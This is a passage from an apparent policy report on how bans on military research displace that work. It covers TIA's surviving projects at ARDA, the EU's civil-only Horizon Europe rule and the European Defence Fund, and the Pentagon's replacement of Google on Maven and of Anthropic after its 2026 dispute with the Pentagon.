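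| Name at DARPA | Name at ARDA | Purpose | Known contract | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Awareness Prototype System | Basketball | Join the separate TIA tools into one system | $19 million, awarded in late 2002 | Funded until at least September 2004 |
| Genoa II | Topsail | Help analysts and officials foresee terrorist attacks | $3.7 million, awarded in October 2005 | Losing its funding in February 2006 |

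Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm owned by the defense company SAIC, was the contractor for the prototype. One of its executives, Brian Sharkey, had helped Poindexter sell the idea of TIA to the Pentagon. After Congress cut off the money, Sharkey told subcontractors by e-mail that "a new sponsor" would let them "continue much of our previous work", which they would now call Basketball. A colleague reminded staff to refer to TIA as terminated. An unclassified Pentagon document from 2004 described Basketball in exactly the words the 2002 contract papers had used for the TIA prototype.

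Sharkey's e-mail comes very close to being a founder's private statement that a project is moving because of a ban, which the history of American spy satellites lacks. He mentioned the loss of the old sponsor but no technical reason for the change. Together with the matching descriptions, the e-mail proves that the ban caused at least one major project to change its sponsor and name and continue in a secret budget. It does not prove that the project would have survived if Congress had passed the ban and the successor clause without the exception. In that case, ARDA would have had to break the law to pay for it.

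*Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a report by the National Research Council, the country's main scientific advisory body, also states that much of the research moved to a group that mainly builds technology for the NSA. But it cites National Journal for this and repeats some of the article's wording, so it does not confirm the story independently. The report's committee based its history of TIA on unclassified public sources and called the result "accurate but possibly incomplete". The Senate aide and the officials who spoke to Sniffen provide better corroboration because they described the transfers before National Journal did, although they did not name Basketball or Topsail.

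The size of the transfer is still unknown. The $19 million contract began about a year before the ban, so DARPA had probably paid part of it already, and $3.7 million is small compared with the roughly $118 million a year that DARPA had to stop spending or give up. Shane Harris, who wrote the National Journal article, said in an interview in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency* that the two projects together made up the bulk of TIA. That may be true of the system's design, but it is hard to reconcile with the known sums unless the secret budget contained much more.

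Some work did stop. DARPA's attempt to identify people by their walk lost its funding, as did LifeLog, a plan for a digital diary of everything a person said and did. The Inspector General wrote in December 2003 that Congress had eliminated funding for most of TIA's components. By February 2006, four months after the new contract, the Air Force laboratory that managed Topsail's contracts said the program was "in the process of being canceled due to lack of funds". Topsail lasted longer because it moved into the secret budget, but it still had to compete for money there.

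### What the intelligence agencies were doing already

In September 2002, a year before the ban on TIA, ARDA awarded $64 million in contracts for a program to search large databases, called Novel Intelligence from Massive Data. The contracts ran for three and a half years and went to more than a dozen companies and university researchers, at least six of whom also worked for Poindexter. The program was already under way before the ban, so the ban did not cause it. Secrecy News thought the program had escaped TIA's fate partly because it kept a low profile and had no figure like Poindexter to attract opposition.

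The NSA and the CIA were also already testing TIA's tools or planning to. DARPA had expected to finish a prototype within three to five years and then give it to agencies like these, so some of the software would probably have ended up inside secret organizations even if Congress had left the program alone. The ban made the secrecy start earlier, during the research, when outsiders still had a chance to influence what the software would do.

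The government still wanted this kind of system after both versions of the program ended. In October 2006 the office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, was developing a system called Tangram to find signs of terrorist planning in records of everyday events. *Total Information Lives Again* (Waterman, 2006) noted how much it resembled TIA. No evidence links Tangram to the old contracts, so the resemblance may show only that several agencies wanted the same kind of system.

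David Sobel, general counsel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigned against TIA, told IEEE Spectrum at the time that closing Poindexter's office "doesn't eliminate the government's datamining initiatives. It drives them underground." Sobel still supported the ban, calling it "a positive first step", though people who oppose bans could easily quote his warning. He spoke before anyone outside government knew which projects had moved, so he was predicting the effect of the exception without direct evidence.

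### Who could still see the work

Before the ban, TIA was unusually easy to examine for a counterterrorism program. Poindexter gave speeches about it, DARPA published its budget, and advocacy groups used the Freedom of Information Act to learn that it had agreed to fund 26 research projects. Members of Congress received a long public report on it and asked the Inspector General to investigate. All of this helped opponents stop it, which gave managers of similar programs a reason to prefer secrecy.

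After the ban, legislators cleared to read the annex could follow the work, but the rest of Congress and the public could not. In February 2006 Senator Ron Wyden, who had led the campaign against TIA, asked at an open hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee whether Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The directors of national intelligence and the FBI said they did not know. General Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA when ARDA took the projects over, replied that he would like to answer in closed session. Wyden sat on the committee, so he could presumably hear that answer, but he could not have used it in public argument.

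The National Research Council judged that Congress had driven the Pentagon's data mining out of public view and freed it from earlier legal restrictions. The second claim goes too far, because section 8131 set new limits on use that still applied after the funding moved. The council's chapter on the program, published online by the National Academies as *The Total/Terrorist Information Awareness Program*, concludes more modestly that congressional oversight of data mining technology had "waned to some degree". That fits the evidence better, because Congress kept control of the money but lost most of the outside scrutiny that had alerted members to problems. A later law required agencies to report their data mining to Congress, and the Department of Defense said the NSA did so in a classified annex.

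It is much harder to say whether the agencies obeyed the limits on use. In December 2005 *The New York Times* revealed that the NSA had been eavesdropping on people in the United States without warrants. TIA's tools could have helped with this, and the NSA had worked alongside the people who built them. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, denied that the NSA had used the tools for domestic eavesdropping as part of his research, but said he could not say what it did separately. Williams (2006), in *The Total Information Awareness Project Lives On*, found the technologies very similar and concluded that domestic use of the TIA tools "has not been proved". An open program might have left enough records to settle the question.

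### The privacy research that ended

While tools for searching records survived, research on protecting the people in those records mostly did not. DARPA had been paying the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California to design a "privacy appliance", a device that would stand between an intelligence analyst and a private database. It was supposed to work in this order:

1. The analyst would send a question about a suspicious pattern, without seeing the underlying records.
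2. The device would search the records and return a general answer with the names removed.
3. It would block combinations of questions that could together identify an ordinary person.
4. It would release a name only to someone with the authority to see it.
5. It would keep a record of every search that nobody could alter, so that auditors could find misuse later.

People outside the government would have operated the controls. Poindexter told CSO that a system like TIA would have been unacceptable without such a device. He wanted to vindicate his program, so his account of the good intentions behind it deserves some caution, but PARC publicly acknowledged that its contract had ended.

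Williams identifies another project with the same purpose, Genisys Privacy Protection, as the one TIA technology that definitely lost its funding and found no other sponsor. National Journal reported that ARDA may have dropped or scaled back the privacy tools built into the prototype itself. Peter Harsha had warned of such an outcome in an April 2004 blog post. In *Total Information Awareness* (Harsha, 2006), he recalled fearing that the rush to kill TIA would end its privacy research and drive the more worrying parts "deeper into the black".

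The limits in section 8131 may have contributed to this loss. The exception covered tools for processing, analysis and collaboration, but did not mention privacy. Since agencies could not lawfully use the tools against citizens at home, ARDA had less reason to fund protections for those citizens' records. If the agencies later gained permission for domestic use, or ignored the limits, they would have the search tools without the safeguards that DARPA had planned to develop alongside the tools.

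Those safeguards were still far from working. The National Research Council's committee found few details on how PARC's device would make records anonymous while keeping them useful to an analyst. One proposed method would report only totals or averages for groups of people, and the committee could not see how an analyst would use them. Protecting each database separately might also fail once an agency combined them, because facts that are harmless on their own can identify someone when put together. By 2008 similar programs had appeared elsewhere in the government, and the committee wrote that nobody involved in them had publicly addressed these problems.

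## The European Union's civil-only research rule and its separate defence fund

When the European Union began funding military research on a large scale, it put the work in a separate program, as Congress did with what was left of TIA. But the EU created its program by public law, with a published budget, which shows that military work can move to another body without becoming secret. The case offers little evidence that a civilian-only rule causes such programs, because the EU's rule seems to have influenced the defense program's form more than the decision to create it.

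### How the civil-only rule works

Horizon Europe is the EU's main research program, with a budget of €95.5 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to EUbusiness' *Horizon Europe* (2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, manages the program, and universities, institutes and companies compete for its grants. Article 7 of the law that created the program requires the research to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications". The previous program, Horizon 2020, had the same rule in its article on research ethics, according to an explanatory note from the Commission.

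Officials apply the rule according to a project's purpose. The European Commission's *Guidance note — Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021) says that research intended for military use cannot receive funding. A technology with both civilian and military uses may still qualify if the project develops it for a civilian use, and arms companies may take part on the same terms. Slides for applicants, titled *Dual use in Horizon Europe*, give the example of augmented-reality glasses that show rescue workers hidden hazards.

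The same reasoning applies to AI. A project to train software that finds avalanche victims in drone footage is eligible, even though an army could adapt the software to find soldiers. A project whose proposal describes finding soldiers is not eligible, even though the two projects might share most of their code and many of their staff.

Applicants declare that their proposal is exclusively civilian, on a form quoted in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions blog's *Is developing materials for defence purposes an eligible topic for MSCA* (2024). Expert reviewers then check this claim, relying mainly on the applicants' description of the project. An applicant with military plans could leave them out of that description. The rule also covers only the funded project, so a company may later sell the results to an army.

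Like the American Space Act, the rule divides work by purpose rather than by technology, so it excludes less AI research with military uses than its wording suggests. Much of the research that armies would find useful can stay in the civilian program, which leaves less work for the rule to push elsewhere.

### What the European Defence Fund pays for

The EU adopted the law creating the European Defence Fund on April 29, 2021, one day after the law creating Horizon Europe. The two programs are more separate in practice than in law. *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021) counts the fund's research as part of Horizon Europe, but the civil-only rule does not apply to it.

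The fund started with just under €8 billion for seven years, about a twelfth of Horizon Europe's budget. Roughly a third was for research and the rest for developing equipment. The Commission planned 23 calls for proposals worth €1.2 billion in the fund's first year, according to Agence Europe's *EU adopts first European Defence Fund annual work programme*.

Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, listed AI, military cloud computing and semiconductors among the technologies the first round would fund, according to EU Reporter. One project from that round, FaRADAI, works on military AI that can learn from small amounts of data.

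The fund's law also bars it from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that leave people no meaningful control over whom they attack. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, describes this law as the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The law still allows work on defenses against such weapons, and it controls only the fund's money, so a member country could develop the weapons themselves at its own expense.

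Companies or institutes from at least three countries normally have to apply together to win a grant. Independent experts score the proposals and help check them for ethical problems. These experts need security clearance, and the Commission may keep their names secret if public security requires it. The EU can pay the full cost of research but usually only about a fifth of the cost of a prototype. Defense ministries often have to pay the rest, which gives them a strong influence over which prototypes go ahead.

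After each round, the Commission publishes a list of the winning projects with their aims, members and EU funding. The technical results can remain secret.

### Defense policy came first

The civil-only rule does not seem to have pushed military research into a new program. Horizon 2020 was already civil-only when it began in 2014, but the Commission did not announce its plan for a defence fund until late 2016, and there is no record of the fund's founders citing the rule as an obstacle. By then Russia had annexed Crimea, and European governments were worried about their security and the high cost of developing weapons separately. The EU tested the idea with a small research scheme in 2017 and a larger one for developing equipment in 2019.

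*Regulation (EU) 2021/697*, which created the fund, opens with the changed geopolitical situation. Its legal basis is the EU's treaty powers over industry and research. The treaties bar the EU from using its common budget for military operations, so the fund's founders had to present it as support for research and industry.

The civil-only rule probably affected the form of the fund. Once governments wanted the EU to pay for weapons research, they had to change the rule, make an exception to it or put the research elsewhere. But they had other reasons to choose a separate program, since weapons research needs rules on classified information and tighter limits on foreign companies.

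Plans for the next budget period (2028–2034) provide better evidence. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed letting Horizon Europe support projects with both civilian and military uses. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) still keeps defense research as a separate program, under a new European Competitiveness Fund. Most of the European Defence Fund's work therefore looks like a baseline program, because the Commission wanted to keep civilian and defense research apart even while relaxing the rule that supposedly separated them.

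### Oversight of the two programs

The same institutions oversee both programs, and most of the differences concern what outsiders can see.

| | Horizon Europe | European Defence Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | Parliament and national governments agree on it | Same |
| Yearly work program | The Commission adopts it after a committee of member countries votes | Same |
| Choice of projects | Independent experts, whose names the Commission publishes | Independent experts with security clearance, whose names it may withhold |
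| Information about projects | Public summaries and free access to scientific papers | Public summaries, but results may be classified |
| Audit | European Court of Auditors | Same |

The European Parliament can argue for a smaller defence fund budget each year, and it votes on whether to approve how the Commission spent the money. But it has no vote on the fund's yearly work program, so it cannot remove individual military AI projects. It has no vote on Horizon Europe's work program either, but journalists and other scientists can at least read the research Horizon Europe funds.

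The European Court of Auditors used its access to examine the small research scheme that preceded the fund, and in 2023 it published a critical report. It found that the scheme had produced limited results by the time the much larger fund began. The public could read this report within about two years of the fund's creation, whereas the American government took more than 30 years even to admit that the National Reconnaissance Office existed.

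These similarities affect the break-even displacement rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 percent of military work would escape oversight in Horizon Europe and 25 percent escapes it in the fund. The break-even rate would be 0.8, so a firewall would increase the amount of work that escapes oversight only if more than 80 percent of the barred work moved to the fund.

The EU is an unusual case, though. It has no army or spy agency that could have hidden the program, and it needed 27 governments to agree on shared funding. National armed forces buy and use what the fund helps develop, and EU institutions have much less power to inspect those forces. The case shows that displaced work need not become secret, but it is weak evidence of what a national government would do with an AI weapons program.

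### Defense companies enter the civilian program

In December 2025 the EU made an exception to the civil-only rule, and military work began to move into the civilian program rather than out of it. The exception applies to the Accelerator, a part of Horizon Europe that finances young companies. The European Parliament approved it by 519 votes to 119, with 25 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament validates interinstitutional agreement on 'mini-omnibus' of legislative amendments* (2025).

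The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) gives two main reasons for turning to the civilian program to support defense start-ups. Existing programs, including the European Defence Fund, were too small, slow or inflexible to help these companies in time, and none of the EU's defense programs could buy company shares directly. The Pentagon had likewise once turned to the civilian Space Shuttle for cheaper and more frequent launches.

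The Commission put the exception into practice in June 2026. Start-ups working on AI and other technologies with both civilian and military uses can now apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million. A further €100 million is for companies developing critical defense technologies, including drones and missile defenses. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) reports that no EU program had bought shares in defense companies before.

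The Commission must include the exception in its regular monitoring of Horizon Europe, which provides some oversight. Under the exception, only companies in the EU, Ukraine, Norway and Iceland may apply for the defense money, and those controlled by other countries need security guarantees approved by their host government. Swiss companies cannot apply, although Switzerland takes part in Horizon Europe. This supports the argument that a firewall helps a research program attract foreign partners, at least for the parts of the program that become military.

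The same law describes AI gigafactories as future "key infrastructure" for AI in defense technologies. These are very large computing centers that the EU plans to support for training advanced models. A civil-only rule on research grants would not stop the armed forces from benefiting from them.

### The dispute over 2028

The December exception applies only until the current budget period ends in 2027. EU institutions are now arguing about whether to adopt a permanent and much broader change.

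In September 2025, research ministers accepted projects with both civilian and military uses, subject to conditions, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed on most of its position in June 2026 but left the budget open. Its *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) calls for research that is "dual-use by design". Some competitions would be only for dual-use technologies, and ordinary competitions could support them too. The Council would also let the European Innovation Council, which includes the Accelerator, support defense start-ups.

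The European Parliament's research committee adopted its own position on November 10, 2026, by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. It wants a budget of €200 billion rather than the €175 billion the Commission proposed. According to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026), the full Parliament still had to approve the position, and negotiations could begin only after the governments had agreed on their own mandate, including funding levels. The EU had therefore not settled the rule for 2028 by late 2026.

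The outcome could matter for very large AI projects, because the Commission's proposal lists next-generation AI among possible "moonshots". This goal overlaps with proposals for a "CERN for AI".

#### Does separation waste research?

Supporters of the change argue that separate programs make Europe pay twice for similar work and leave useful results unused. The rules do make it hard to place projects with both civilian and military uses. Horizon Europe normally requires research to focus exclusively on civilian uses, while the European Defence Fund requires its research projects to focus exclusively on military ones. A team that openly wants to build navigation software for both ambulances and armored vehicles does not clearly fit either program.

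A study for the European Parliament's science and technology panel recommends giving priority in the next budget to technologies with both civilian and military uses. Nadine Whelpton, who co-wrote the study, argues in the European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) that Europe is good at science but weak at turning it into industry. Europe has one of the world's highest concentrations of quantum researchers but holds about 10 percent of quantum patents, compared with about 49 percent for the United States.

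These figures show a problem with commercialization, but not that the civil-only rule caused it. Whelpton named the shortage of risk capital for growing companies as the biggest barrier. More than 230 defense start-ups have appeared in Europe since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the civil-only rule was in force for almost all of that time. This evidence supports helping companies grow, as the December exception does, more than it supports allowing military aims in ordinary research grants.

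#### Why universities object

The European University Association, which represents more than 900 universities and other members, fears that the Council's plan would weaken the civilian character of the whole program. It would accept research with military uses in clearly marked competitions with strong safeguards, so that other researchers would know which competitions allowed it (EUA, 2026). It strongly opposes funding purely defense projects, even though the Council has capped their budget.

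Christian Ehler, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the program, told Science|Business in 2025 that he was "relatively sceptical" about merging civilian and military research. He thinks defense work belongs mainly in the European Defence Fund but would not exclude basic research just because it might have military uses. Another objection is that a larger research budget is worth less to civilian scientists if defense projects take much of the increase.

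The University of Bremen adopted the first German civil clause, a commitment to do only civilian research, in 1986. Such clauses are hard to enforce because the German constitution protects researchers' freedom to choose their subjects. Jürgen Scheffran defends them on the more modest ground that they raise the barriers to military research. His argument also applies to Horizon Europe. If military aims could improve an applicant's chances of a grant, some scientists would add them to projects they would otherwise have kept civilian.

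Civil clauses probably displace some work, but they do not usually make it secret. Germany's Fraunhofer Society, a large network of applied research institutes, openly runs several that work for the defense ministry. A physicist at a university with a civil clause can move to one of these institutes, which the ministry would have funded even without civil clauses.

### The AI Act stops at military systems

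The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to AI systems developed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the developer is a defense ministry or a private company. When legislators adopted the Act in 2024, they justified this exemption by saying that the EU treaties leave national security to each member country and that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force.

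The exclusion, like the civil-only rule, is based on purpose. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and armies, the Act still applies to it. If an army lends a purely military system to the police, the system must meet the Act's requirements for that use. A developer could avoid the Act by making a product only for the armed forces, but few companies would give up the civilian market just to avoid the Act.

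The gap matters more for work that has already moved to military use. If the team with the drone software rebuilt it solely to find soldiers, the team would lose access to ordinary Horizon Europe grants, and the finished system would fall outside the AI Act. International humanitarian law and national military rules would still apply. The European Defence Fund's ban on lethal weapons without meaningful human control would also apply if the fund paid for the work, but a defence ministry could avoid that condition by paying for everything itself.

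## Google, Anthropic and the Pentagon's choice of other AI suppliers

Since 2018, Google and Anthropic have each refused to let the Pentagon use their technology as it wanted, and both times other companies took over the work. Both companies acted on their own policies and contract terms, so neither case involved a civilian firewall set by law. A company's limit covers only its own products, and the company can drop it at any time. But the two cases show how quickly the Pentagon can find another supplier for military AI work.

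### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it was collecting drone video faster than its analysts could watch it. AI software would pick out vehicles, people and other objects in the video. The project was public, but Google had not announced that it was a contractor, and many of its employees found out from the press in early 2018. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and some resigned.

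In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. Within a week it published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

Other contractors continued the work. Palantir, a data analysis company that had long held military and intelligence contracts, became the best known. Maven grew from a tool for labeling video into a system that combines many kinds of intelligence and helps officers choose targets. In May 2024 the Pentagon announced a Maven contract for Palantir worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that by March 2026 Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security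 agencies had a potential value of more than $1 billion.

Google's departure may have delayed Maven, but it did not stop the project from growing. Google kept working on it until its contract ended, which gave the Pentagon about nine months to arrange a replacement.

Google worked on Maven without any published limits of its own on military AI, and Palantir then took over the work without a pledge like the one Google had just made. Congress paid for Maven throughout and could question the Pentagon about it. But Google's employees had also acted as an informal check, since their protest turned a little-known contract into a public issue. People who join Palantir know that it works for armies and spy agencies, so they are less likely to protest.

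Part of Maven later moved to a more secretive agency. In 2023, four years after Google left, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency took over much of the program. The agency analyzes satellite and aerial images and has a classified budget. There is no sign that Google's departure caused the move.

In February 2025, after less than seven years, Google removed its pledge about weapons and surveillance from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon named Google among seven companies whose AI it would use on classified networks, according to Army Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026). Congress can also repeal a firewall, but only after a public vote.

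### The two limits Anthropic kept

By 2026 Maven depended partly on Anthropic, another company that limited military use of its AI. Jeans and Stone found that Palantir's Maven software used several workflows built with Anthropic's model, Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of what followed.

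American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed much military work, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping them.

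The Pentagon accepted these terms for about two years. In the fall of 2025 it began discussing wider use of Claude and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

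Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself. He also said that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not have met his concern about surveillance.

The Pentagon argued that the government decides how to fight wars, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Such a call could be unworkable during a battle. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government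 or decline its business, but thinks a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security.

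Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, though the Pentagon later narrowed the ban to cover only work on defense contracts. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

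The cause of this move is much clearer than in most of the earlier cases, because Hegseth said publicly that the Pentagon was replacing Anthropic over its terms. The move happened only because Anthropic set limits and the Pentagon refused to work with them.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day as Trump's order. It published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on February 28 and added stronger wording on surveillance two days later. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

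| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement, as amended on March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Military use allowed, apart from listed restrictions | "All lawful purposes", with some stated limits |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
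| What the company can see | No direct view of how the military uses the model | OpenAI runs its own monitoring software, and some of its staff have security clearance |
| Where the model runs | On systems run by the Pentagon or its contractors | Only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field |

OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's. It applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it adds little to rules the Pentagon already has to follow, some of which the Pentagon writes itself. OpenAI says later changes could not loosen the limits because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. But the published sentence on human control gives no date for those laws and policies. The only dated reference is to a 2023 Pentagon directive on testing autonomous systems.

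The surveillance wording is more specific than Anthropic's ban. American agencies can often buy personal data, such as location records, that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The March 2 amendment covers purchased data. OpenAI also said the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement.

OpenAI relies more on its technical controls than on the agreement's wording. It says it can update the software that checks for forbidden uses and doesn't have to supply a version without safeguards. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not allow. Keeping models off weapons is a sensible precaution, but a model in a distant data center could still help choose targets for a weapon with a working data link.

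If OpenAI's account is accurate, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic, which could not see how the Pentagon used its model, with OpenAI, which can. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic wanted too much control over operations. The difference may be that OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which formally left the Pentagon with the final say. OpenAI is also describing its own contract, and people outside the company and the government cannot check its claims about monitoring.

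Neither company's surveillance limit protects non-Americans outside the United States. Irion (2026) points out in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* that American law already permits extensive surveillance of foreigners abroad. She also doubts that contract terms can prevent mass surveillance and thinks only limits built into the model would be reliable.

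### The court cases

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

In August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on the first law, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system or secretly interfere with it. She found no reason to expect this from a company that had openly stated its terms. Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Michael had also written to Amodei on March 4, a day after Hegseth formally approved the designation, that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticizing it in public. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

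The federal appeals court in Washington heard the second case. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, and on September 25 it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it no longer works as the military needs, and the majority held that good intentions were no defense. It reasoned that Anthropic could not change an installed model but could shape the next one through training, and that the Pentagon would need new models. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

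Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive interference, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

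The second designation therefore remains in force. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the government since 2018.

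Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not restore its limits. Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic did not dispute this. The two courts were reviewing how the government had treated Anthropic after it refused, not whether the military may use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

### How long the replacement took

OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's deadline, but removing Claude was a much slower process. Hegseth's six-month deadline for removing it would have fallen on August 27. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that a March Pentagon memo moved the date to September 2 and an April memo moved it to September 29. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that on September 11 officials expected to have all classified AI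 work off Anthropic's models by October. The change would therefore take about seven months, even with the defense secretary pushing for it.

One reason was that many contractors did not know where they were using Claude. Software companies build on each other's products, so a military program might depend on Claude through a supplier's supplier. Palantir also had to replace Claude inside Maven. But agencies could keep using Claude while they prepared to switch, so the seven months are better evidence of effort and expense than of lost military capability. MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit* reported that Michael expected little disruption.

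The government did not give up Anthropic's technology entirely either. In April 2026, news reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the NSA had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, even though officials had called the company a security risk. Lin's temporary order was blocking Trump's ban at the time.

### Was the replacement more secret?

The Pentagon's work with its new AI suppliers seems no more secret than its work with Anthropic was. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). The companies that replaced Anthropic also work on classified networks, so most legislators and the public could see little of how the military used AI before or after the switch.

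People outside the government now know far more about what the Pentagon asks of AI suppliers than they did in 2025. OpenAI published parts of its contract, which it might not have done without the argument over Anthropic's. The lawsuits made public months of emails between Amodei and Michael, along with the Pentagon's internal reasons for the designation.

Much less is known about the agreements of May 1. The Pentagon said the seven companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google, would provide AI for "lawful operational use", a phrase that adds no limit beyond the law. The announcement did not show which companies had negotiated further limits. The South China Morning Post counted eight companies, including Oracle.

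Congressional oversight was weak for reasons that had little to do with secrecy. The law behind the first designation required Hegseth to tell several congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that did not discuss any milder measures. Anthropic could go to court over this because it had lost business and had the money to sue, but a person the military wrongly surveilled might never find out and so be unable to sue.

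### Did refusing change anything besides the supplier?

There is a strong case that it did not. Maven grew far larger without Google, and Google later returned to classified military work. OpenAI replaced Anthropic on the day the Pentagon cut ties, and within about nine weeks the Pentagon had agreements with at least seven companies.

Anthropic's refusal may also have made the next refusal less effective. Michael recalled, in remarks quoted by Fortune, that the Pentagon's leaders were alarmed to find how much they might depend on one software provider. He said the Pentagon needed "more than one option, ideally all options", according to MeriTalk. A company that now objects to some military use will have less bargaining power than Anthropic had, because the Pentagon can turn to several others that are already approved. But the Pentagon would have gained some of these suppliers anyway. OpenAI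 says it had been preparing for classified work, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) notes that the Pentagon was already using technology from OpenAI and SpaceX.

However, replacing Claude took the Pentagon months of work, and the dispute probably affected what OpenAI asked for. OpenAI announced limits on the same two subjects as Anthropic's and added a third, on automated high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scores. It strengthened the surveillance wording within days, while critics were comparing the two companies. Irion describes OpenAI as "scrambling to clarify" its safeguards. OpenAI says it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible. OpenAI might have asked for similar limits without the dispute, but it is hard to believe the company would have amended a signed contract so quickly.

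The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the second view in Anthropic's case, but barely supports it at all in Google's. Anthropic's refusal had little effect on how much AI the Pentagon uses, but it probably improved the published terms of one replacement contract, at least on surveillance.

Neither case shows what happened to the uses that the companies prohibited. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Anthropic's terms allowed most of the work it lost, such as intelligence analysis. It lost that work because the Pentagon would not accept a supplier that set any limits of its own. The displacement rate covers only barred work, so it remains unknown for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The quick switch also depended on several other American companies selling the Pentagon similar models.

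## Whether a civilian AGI program would displace military work

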